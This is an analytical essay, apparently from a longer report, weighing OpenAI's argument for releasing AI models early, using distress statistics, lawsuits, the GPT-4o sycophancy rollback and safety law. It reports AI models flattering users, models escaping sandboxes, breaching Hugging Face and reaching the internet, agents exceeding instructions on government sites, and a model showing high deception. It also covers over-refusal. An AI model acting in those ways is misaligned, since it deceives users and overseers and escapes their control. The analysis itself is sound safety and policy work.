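Lawsuits describe individual cases and cannot show how common such cases are. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates based on its own analysis of conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026 but gave no new percentages. The last column below assumes the October percentages still held.

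| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Adding the rows together could count some people more than once, because one person can appear in several rows. The numbers are also weekly, and the total over a year would be larger because different people go through a crisis in different weeks. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the estimates a lot.

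The figures measure distress that people express to ChatGPT, not harm that ChatGPT causes. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15% because the periods and populations differ too much, but any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are at risk, regardless of its effect on them.

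In his testimony, Raine cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before they die by suicide. Altman had worked this out in an interview from two round numbers. About 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and about a tenth of the world's people use ChatGPT. He assumed that a tenth of those who died had used it too, and had probably talked to it about suicide. The estimate doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because it would be the same if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone or if it saved lives.

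The estimates do show how much depends on the quality of the replies. As an illustration, if ChatGPT's answers made things decisively worse for one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, that would be 120 people a week. If the answers decisively helped one in 1,000, that would be 1,200. Nobody has measured either rate, and OpenAI's published figures are compatible with a product that does far more good than harm or the reverse.

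### Evidence on cause

To find out whether chatbots harm or help, researchers have to compare people who use them with similar people who don't, or who use them differently. The few studies that come close to making this comparison have measured milder outcomes than suicide or psychosis.

In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

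Evidence of benefit comes from different products. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot their team had built, and put another 104 on a waiting list. Among those with access, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, much more than among those on the waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, whereas most people use chatbots without this supervision. Maples and colleagues (2024) had earlier surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 said without being asked that the app had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts or had ended such thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and could have missed people whom the app had failed.

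These results suggest that chatbots can help vulnerable people as well as harm them. They don't show that a general-purpose chatbot released to everyone is safe for vulnerable people, because the best result came from a specialised system used under supervision. The evidence on severe harm is still mainly individual cases, and in each one people dispute what would have happened without the chatbot.

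### People who never used the product

Some of the alleged victims took no part in the conversations with the chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. A federal judge doubted that the coordinated state cases would resolve the suit, so he let it go ahead alongside them, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

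In another federal case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The product's part in the harm is plainer with sexualised images than in cases like these, where a court has to trace the harm through another person's decision. In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to have Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs that other people had posted. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the images Grok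 made on X over 11 days and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in that time, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group looked only at the images, so its total includes an unknown number that show invented people or adults who had agreed.

X limited image generation to paying customers on 9 January 2026, and a few days later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then copies of the images were already circulating, and changes to Grok could not remove them. The people in the photographs had not accepted any terms of use, and closing an account would not have protected them.

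xAI is not OpenAI, and its conduct is no test of how carefully OpenAI releases its products. The episode bears on the wider claim that AI products at this stage can do only tolerable harm. It also taught very little. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed for years, and a tester with a handful of photographs could have found the fault in an afternoon.

### Release as an experiment on the public

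Meetali Jain, the founding director of Tech Justice Law, accuses OpenAI of "treating the general public like guinea pigs". Philosophers of technology have worked out when such an experiment would be acceptable. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel starts from Collingridge's dilemma and, like OpenAI, doubts that prediction can solve it. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks, and he regards introducing it into society as a social experiment. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people confide in fits this description well.

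To decide when such experiments are acceptable, van de Poel reviewed three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule. He sorted their requirements under four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice) and adapted them into sixteen conditions for experimental technology.

Van de Poel leaves individual informed consent out of his sixteen conditions for two main reasons. A developer often can't identify everyone whom a technology will affect, and if it could, requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to society. A developer also can't tell people about risks that nobody yet knows. Instead, he asks that people be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that those involved have a say in it and a right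 to withdraw.

The first reason is weaker for chatbots than for his examples, such as nuclear power. A company can easily identify users with accounts and could ask each one to join a trial of a new model, much as the WildChat project asked people to share their conversations. The second reason still applies, although a company can at least tell users that it expects to discover serious faults while they use the product. Individual consent was never possible for someone like Suzanne Adams, or for a woman whose photograph a stranger gives to Grok, so van de Poel's substitutes matter more in these cases.

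Seven of his conditions concern harm. One is that developers first use every other reasonable means of learning about the risks. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI described new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. Unless these depended on some recent advance, the company could have built similar ones before Adam Raine's death and used them to look for the kind of failure his family alleges. Another condition is that developers monitor the experiment while addressing privacy concerns. OpenAI's estimates of distress come from such monitoring, but closer monitoring would mean more scrutiny of the most private things people write.

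A developer must be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. Developers can usually change or withdraw a hosted chatbot, so the obstacle is more often willingness. Raine asked OpenAI either to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or to withdraw GPT-4o immediately, and OpenAI did neither at the time.

The conditions that consumer chatbots meet least well are containment of risk and deliberate scaling up. Van de Poel borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of experimenting in a limited part of society, so that mistakes stay small and people can learn from them. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 partly followed this approach, but iterative deployment does not limit how many people are exposed to each new model. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly doubled between April 2025 and February 2026, and a major new model can reach most of them within days or weeks.

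The experiment should also stay flexible and avoid lock-in, where people can no longer easily change course. ChatGPT's software is flexible, but people's habits of using it are less so. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, attached users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. The last condition about harm is that the experiment should not undermine resilience, society's capacity to cope with surprises. A chatbot that displaced friends and family would undermine it. The Raines allege that this happened to Adam, but whether it happens widely is unknown.

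Van de Poel places two conditions under doing good. The first is that it must be reasonable to expect social benefits, which it clearly is for a general-purpose chatbot. He does not require proof that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody can provide it for a new technology. The second is a clear division of responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. At present, courts are deciding who is responsible after the harm has happened. OpenAI has argued that Adam misused its product and that it had no duty to warn about the Florida gunman, while the plaintiffs hold it responsible for what its product foreseeably does. Van de Poel's framework gives the plaintiffs some support. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies the framework to AI at work, notes that people do not always use technologies as engineers intended. An experiment that protects only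 people who follow the rules therefore leaves out much of what it should test.

The record on autonomy is mixed. ChatGPT warns users that it makes mistakes, but the Raines thought of it as a study tool, and the states allege that OpenAI misled parents about its safety. No democratic body approved ChatGPT before its launch. Users can influence the product through complaints and ratings, but they have no formal say in what OpenAI releases or when it stops. They can close their accounts, but that option helps less once someone has become dependent or delusional, and it does not protect bystanders.

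The remaining three conditions concern justice. One is that vulnerable people should stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or particularly benefit from it. OpenAI added protection late, introducing parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam's death. In February 2026 it was preparing a feature that lets adults name a contact for the company to alert.

Hazards and benefits should be fairly shared. Many users benefit from ChatGPT, OpenAI gains revenue and knowledge, and if the company is right, future people will have safer systems. The worst harm falls on a small number of people who may get none of these benefits. Harm should also be reversible, or the victims should receive compensation. Death is irreversible, and families who seek compensation have to win it in court against a company that denies responsibility.

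A technology that fails several conditions can still be acceptable. Van de Poel presents them as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and he warns against using them as a checklist. Philosophers also dispute the word "experiment". According to the *Editors' Overview* of a collection on the subject, Sven Ove Hansson insists on distinguishing experiments from mere observation, and Peter Kroes argues that the usual idea of experimental control loses its meaning when what is being studied is part of society.

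A company that gives learning as a reason to release a system early has made the public's experience part of its method, and can reasonably expect people to ask for some of the protections that research subjects have. A shop that learns from customers' complaints is not doing research on them. OpenAI could say that it likewise sells a useful product and observes what happens, but that defence is awkward because its safety argument gives learning as a reason for early release.

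### The cost of holding a product back

Defenders of early release can reply that all products reveal faults in use. Drug trials, for example, miss rare side effects just as laboratory tests miss rare failures, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval and sometimes withdraw a drug that had passed every test. Nobody concludes that the first patients to buy it were victims of an unethical experiment. But the comparison only partly supports OpenAI's case, because a drug reaches those patients after trials on volunteers who consented and after a regulator has reviewed the results. It justifies monitoring a product after release, but not shortening the testing beforehand.

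Their other reply is that withholding a useful system also harms people, such as someone it would have helped to find a diagnosis or given a reason to call a friend. Nobody can identify these people, and they don't bring lawsuits. Safeguards that refuse too much can do the same kind of harm. Ateev Mehrotra, a professor at Brown University's school of public health, told Fortune (2025) that cautious lawyers might want chatbots to refuse any question containing the word suicide, and "that's not what we want". He believes that far more Americans now turn to chatbots for guidance than to mental health specialists. He also pointed out that chatbots don't have a doctor's responsibility to intervene when a patient is at high risk.

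Raine disagrees where children are concerned. He wants ChatGPT to have no conversations with minors about self-harm, because he thinks these conversations take the place of people who could step in. A company can reconcile the two positions by setting different rules for adults and children, if it can tell which users are children.

The argument about unseen victims is strongest against keeping chatbots from the public altogether, which few of the plaintiffs demand. It is much weaker as a reason to hurry the release of a particular model. People who wait for a new model can usually keep using the old one, so they miss only the new model's improvements, and only until it is released. Raine told the Senate that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat a competing Google product. If he is right, full testing would have meant a few more months with GPT-4o's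 predecessor.

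## Whether developers correct what they find

Longer testing would have protected GPT-4o's users only if OpenAI had acted on the results. The third step of the company's argument is that it does act on them. The best-documented test of that claim is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The sycophancy update

OpenAI explained the episode twice. In the first and shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes in some detail how the company trains and checks its models. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

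OpenAI adjusts a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data.

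Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

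OpenAI's checks before launch gave conflicting results. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

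Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable figures over the testers' impression, and later called that "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished by the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about another day.

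OpenAI corrected this quickly, but the episode is weaker as evidence for releasing models early, because a cheap test could have revealed the fault before public use did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has written that the company could have tested for sycophancy with less than $10 worth of computing power. Anthropic had published research in 2022 on how to measure it, and OpenAI's own testers had sensed that something was wrong.

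The episode also complicates the idea that developers learn from use. Users' approval helped to train the fault into the model, and OpenAI then launched it because other users approved of it. But complaints and close monitoring after the full release exposed the problem.

OpenAI changed its procedure as well as the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the user figures are good. This promise is the most important because it would have reversed the April decision. Until then, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they had not stopped releases.

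### GPT-4o's return and retirement

Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so by rolling it back, OpenAI restored roughly the version of GPT-4o that he had used and that his family blames for his death.

When users protested in August 2025 that GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer, because users had complained that it was too formal, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In September it began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to models it considered safer, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. This reduced the risk of keeping GPT-4o, but it also shows that OpenAI knew the model needed extra safeguards.

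OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten months after the sycophancy update. It said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day and newer models now had the qualities those users valued, and it did not present the retirement as a safety correction.

A developer that withdraws a model abruptly may harm the people most attached to it, so there was reason to be careful about the timing. Adler's essay mentions a 35-year-old man who ended his life after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he had called his "beloved", though one case can't show how common the danger is.

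### Measured improvement

OpenAI has published scores that suggest its later models behave better. When it launched GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them. In October 2025, it compared an updated GPT-5 with the version launched in August, and published the comparison alongside estimates of how many users were in distress.

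| OpenAI's test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies | 14.5% (GPT-4o) | under 6% (GPT-5) |
| Acceptable replies about suicide and self-harm | 77% (August GPT-5) | 91% (October GPT-5) |
| Acceptable replies about psychosis and mania | 27% (August GPT-5) | 92% (October GPT-5) |
| Acceptable replies about emotional reliance | 50% (August GPT-5) | 97% (October GPT-5) |

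OpenAI wrote these tests, chose the conversations and used automatic graders to produce the scores. It also asked clinicians it had recruited to compare replies from the October model and GPT-4o. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the newer model in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was good only 71 to 77% of the time.

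OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the 9% of replies about suicide that remained unacceptable is not the rate at which ChatGPT fails people in crisis, and nobody can convert the 14-point gain into a number of people helped. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies had become 65 to 80% rarer in recent live traffic, but it did not publish the underlying rates.

The improvement is probably real, since the clinicians' judgements and the automatic scores both show it. But the August model's low scores are awkward for OpenAI, which launched it more than three months after writing that it needed to take great care with people who use ChatGPT for personal advice. By the standards OpenAI adopted in October, nearly three-quarters of the model's replies to the hard cases about psychosis and mania were unacceptable.

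### Adler's argument

Adler made his case in a New York Times essay in October 2025, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems linked to ChatGPT and would let verified adults use it for erotica. Adler doubted that the problems had been mitigated and asked for proof.

He had seen OpenAI correct a problem that it found through use. In 2021, when he led product safety there, his team discovered that a customer's role-playing game was using the company's models to write sexual stories, some of them about abuse. By one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses because it lacked the tools to manage them safely, and it lost some business as a result.

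Adler argues that harm to users' mental health is visible and measurable, while other dangers, such as AI systems that deceive people, are harder to see. He thinks a company should show it can manage the first kind of danger before it asks the public to trust it with the second. He wants OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. He called OpenAI's October estimates a small step and objected that they included no earlier figures for comparison. He wanted evidence of whether fewer people were getting into trouble, not just test scores showing that one model answers better than another.

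Someone could object that the two kinds of danger call for different skills. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it reviewed a model's general behaviour less rigorously than the severe risks it tracked formally, such as help with biological weapons. Its carelessness about flattery might therefore be weak evidence of how it handles the risk of helping with weapons.

But the choice OpenAI faced in April 2025 is likely to recur. Staff will feel uneasy about a model, but the measurements will look good and the company will have commercial reasons to proceed. If anything, the choice will be harder with a model that can deceive its testers. Adler's argument is therefore most convincing when a company fails to manage visible harm, which is a good reason to distrust it. Success would not show that the company can manage harm it cannot see.

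A year after the essay, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a "Community safety report" dated 30 October 2026. One report would not meet Adler's demand, because the public could track progress only if OpenAI repeated the same measurements at regular intervals.

### Commercial pressure

Correcting a fault can cost a company users, time or revenue, and former staff have described how each of these can delay it.

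Adler's main concern is competition. When he interviewed at OpenAI in 2020, its charter warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines, Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The Decoder noted reports that spring that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then one of its senior safety staff, replied that automation had let the company strike "a good balance". Automation does save time, but the April update passed its automatic tests, and human testers noticed something wrong.

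Engagement works against correction more directly, because the fault itself may bring people back. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that people who tried the version of GPT-4o later withdrawn for sycophancy were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. They also reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI published its improved mental health scores that same month.

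Advertising may strengthen this incentive. A customer on a fixed subscription costs the company more the longer they talk, but with advertising, longer conversations can bring in more revenue. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, warned in the New York Times that the company was creating a financial incentive to override its own rules. She wrote that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on these disclosures could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands.

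OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps them away from sensitive topics such as mental health. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but worried about what would come later. Developers also have commercial reasons to correct faults. Businesses want accurate answers, and a public embarrassment such as the April update can drive customers away. These reasons are weaker for faults that many users enjoy, such as flattery, than for faults that users notice and dislike.

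### The pauses and the cancelled launch of 2026

The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from the second half of 2026, when it repeatedly accepted large costs in response to safety problems.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Axios reported. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then gradually restored the work under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much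 computing power as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI's Astra model had no part in the Hugging Face breach, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed its development after internal evaluations. OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and confirmed this in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. The rating meant that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

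The delay was short. Two days later OpenAI launched Astra for a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The rules OpenAI described in 2024 would have required safeguards to lower the rating to "Medium" before release. OpenAI had since replaced that requirement with a judgement about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

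A second pause followed in September. An agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that run and then all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. That week it also disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. The pause ended on 1 October.

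On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

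OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the full, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. The September incident illustrates the difficulty, because the company's safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

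In November OpenAI announced a fuller set of procedures, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides among the stages of research, internal use and release. A model now needs a review before moving to the next stage. Training is done without live internet access. OpenAI can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

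Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI that has campaigned over its restructuring, called this limited evidence that the nonprofit overseeing the company was trying to do its job.

Others welcomed the decisions but did not want to depend on them. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre, in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that such choices should not rest only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that people debated the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a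 carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios in August that market pressure would partly determine how long the developers' efforts lasted and how strong they were.

### What prompted each correction

These decisions show that OpenAI can stop when it finds a serious problem. The case for early release also requires that OpenAI learned about these problems from public use, but most of what it knew came from other sources.

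| Correction | What prompted it | Did public use reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rollback, April 2025 | Monitoring and complaints after launch | Yes, though testers had felt something was off |
| Retraining on mental health, October 2025 | Distress among ChatGPT users | Yes |
| Training pause, summer 2026 | Breach of Hugging Face during testing | No |
| Slower development of Astra, August 2026 | Internal evaluations | No |
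| Training pause, September 2026 | An agent in a training run reached the internet | No |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal testing | No |

The safety cases and the November procedures mainly continue the work that followed the 2026 incidents, so they too resulted more from events inside the company. Although some of these incidents affected outsiders such as Hugging Face, a model's escape from a test is a failure of containment, and public release would not have been the way to discover it.

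The table may understate what OpenAI learned from its users. In May 2025, because of the sycophancy episode, the company promised that deception and similar faults could block a launch. Sixteen months later it cancelled a launch partly because of deception. OpenAI has not said that the promise led to the cancellation, and a deceptive model with Astra's abilities would have been alarming even without the sycophancy episode. Still, this is the most promising example of a fault in a consumer product changing a rule that later mattered for a more dangerous model.

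The two groups of corrections also differ in firmness. OpenAI halted expensive training over incidents inside its laboratories, but kept GPT-4o available to paying customers for about six months after restoring it. The company may take catastrophic risk more seriously than harm to individual users. Stopping a training run may also be easier because, unlike withdrawing a popular product, it disappoints no customers.

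### What the law makes companies report

Outside pressure could make correction less dependent on a company's goodwill. Courts can hold developers liable after harm occurs. Two US states require developers to report some incidents to the government, but their definitions of a reportable incident exclude nearly all the consumer harm that OpenAI's critics describe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

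- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

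The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

On a plain reading, this law would not have required OpenAI to report the sycophancy update. It also would not require OpenAI to report a suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, because a chatbot that encourages a user is not out of its developer's control in the ordinary sense. Even a hundred such deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe, because they would happen separately and involve none of the conduct the law lists. Some of the 2026 incidents might fall outside the law too. The breach of Hugging Face was a cyberattack by AI models, but nothing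 suggests that it injured anyone or caused damage on the scale of a billion dollars.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Lawmakers amended it to bring its terms close to California's, so it has much the same gap. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, follows the same division, with processes for catastrophic risks as California defines them and for "systemic" risks under the European Union's AI Act.

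European law sets a lower threshold. Its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person or serious harm to someone's health, and under the code of practice for the most capable models, developers should report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer could still dispute whether its model caused a death, as OpenAI does in the Raine case.

California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, which may cover ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. The referral count would have the same gap as the count OpenAI cited in its answer to the Raines.

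## Whether lessons from today's systems hold for more dangerous ones

A developer could fix every fault in its current products and still be unprepared for a dangerous system. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on its fourth step, transfer, which is the claim that lessons from work on chatbots also apply to systems that could cause a catastrophe.

### The case for transfer

OpenAI expects lessons from today's systems to carry over to more dangerous ones because it thinks capability grows in small increments, so that each system closely resembles the one before. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), similarly assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. One argument for this is that large, sudden jumps have been rare in technology generally. If this assumption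 holds, DeepMind can prepare for the improvements it currently foresees and doesn't need safety methods that would work on an arbitrarily capable system. The paper also describes public release as valuable, because a company's many users will probably discover a capability that its staff have missed.

Some evidence from consecutive models supports the premise that lessons from today's systems hold for later ones. In OpenAI's replay study, the previous model's rates of ordinary misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as the replay did.

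The case for early release is stronger if some of today's faults are early forms of dangerous ones. A model that flatters users has learned to favor approval over accuracy, and a more capable one might tell its supervisors what they want to hear. Calculator hacking did little harm in ChatGPT, but a model that found a similar shortcut through a safety test could do a lot of harm. Developers can study these faults now, while they are common and usually easy to fix.

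Flattery in today's models may only superficially resemble deception in more dangerous ones. A model can flatter people simply because training rewarded flattery. A model that deceived its developers to avoid correction would also have to understand its own situation and act on that understanding. A fix for flattery might do nothing to prevent that kind of deception.

OpenAI conceded part of this in its 2025 statement, calling earlier insights "useful but not definitive" and warning against assuming that current methods will produce alignment by default. That caveat already applied to its own products, because in the same statement OpenAI described models that reason in writing before they answer as a "new paradigm" that it was still learning to make safe.

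### Smooth progress and sudden consequences

DeepMind's assumption concerns growth relative to computing power, research effort and data, not growth over time. In the same document, DeepMind considers it plausible that explosive growth could begin in the near future. If AI systems speed up research, several generations of models could arrive in the time that one takes now. Developers would have as many generations to learn from as before, but less time to learn from each.

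Safeguards can also fall behind without any jump in capability, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows with a short formula. Let C_AI be the capability of AI systems and C_control the capability that people can keep under control, both on one fixed scale. The gap between them at time *t* is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them grows, even if both curves are smooth. The paper adds that a growing gap may still be small, and that safeguards that start with a good margin can stay adequate as the demands on them rise. In these terms, iterative deployment works if developers learn enough from each release to raise C_control as fast as the next release raises C_AI. The formula clarifies the dispute but can't settle it, because nobody has a scale that measures both quantities.

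Smooth growth in capability can also have abrupt effects. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, and a model has to get every one right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Tests of each step would show steady improvement, but completed projects would be very rare for a long time and then increase rapidly. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't retry, so real cases will be less regular. But it gives developers a reason to measure the steps in a laboratory, because public use may show little until the model is already dangerous.

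Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that if AI is of limited use while a task still needs a person at some stage, removing the last need for a person matters far more than the improvements that led up to it.

### Large steps between releases

In 2025, Robert Trager questioned whether iterative deployment would work at its best for some of OpenAI's new systems, which might differ too much from earlier ones. Mowshowitz lists several past releases that felt like jumps to him, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. He offers no measure to support these impressions.

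Firmer evidence came later, when the UK AI Security Institute measured a large jump in GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve mathematics without written working. The jump weakened a safety method that relies on reading what models write. Mowshowitz expects the most important changes to be of this kind. He thinks safety methods are likely to stop working at about the same time as their failures become much more dangerous, because one is a main cause of the other.

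The risk that a safety method will stop working also accumulates over small changes. If a method had a 90% chance of still working after each new release, its chance of still working after five would be about 59%. A developer therefore has to keep checking whether old lessons hold for new models, even when no single release seems like a large change.

A defender of OpenAI can reply to Trager that developers partly choose how large the steps are. A company can release intermediate versions, or give a small group access to a new model before everyone else. It can also keep the model on its own computers instead of publishing the weights. Mowshowitz accepts bolder releases in that case, because the developer has better options if something goes wrong.

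But a company that releases more capable models to the public in small steps may still take a large step internally. If its best internal model is far ahead of its public one, its staff face the whole jump in capability at once, with only the lessons from weaker models to guide them.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it, an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI have pressed hardest. They argue that developers can safely test alignment methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. Eventually those methods have to work on a system strong enough to do so, and if they fail then, nobody will be able to correct them.

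A sudden leap in capability would give developers less time to learn from earlier systems, but they could run out of time even if progress is gradual. If they need thirty rounds of correction to make a method reliable, and a system capable of irreversible harm arrives after twenty, they will fail. The problems they need to solve also change as models become more capable, so some of what they learn in the early rounds may no longer apply.

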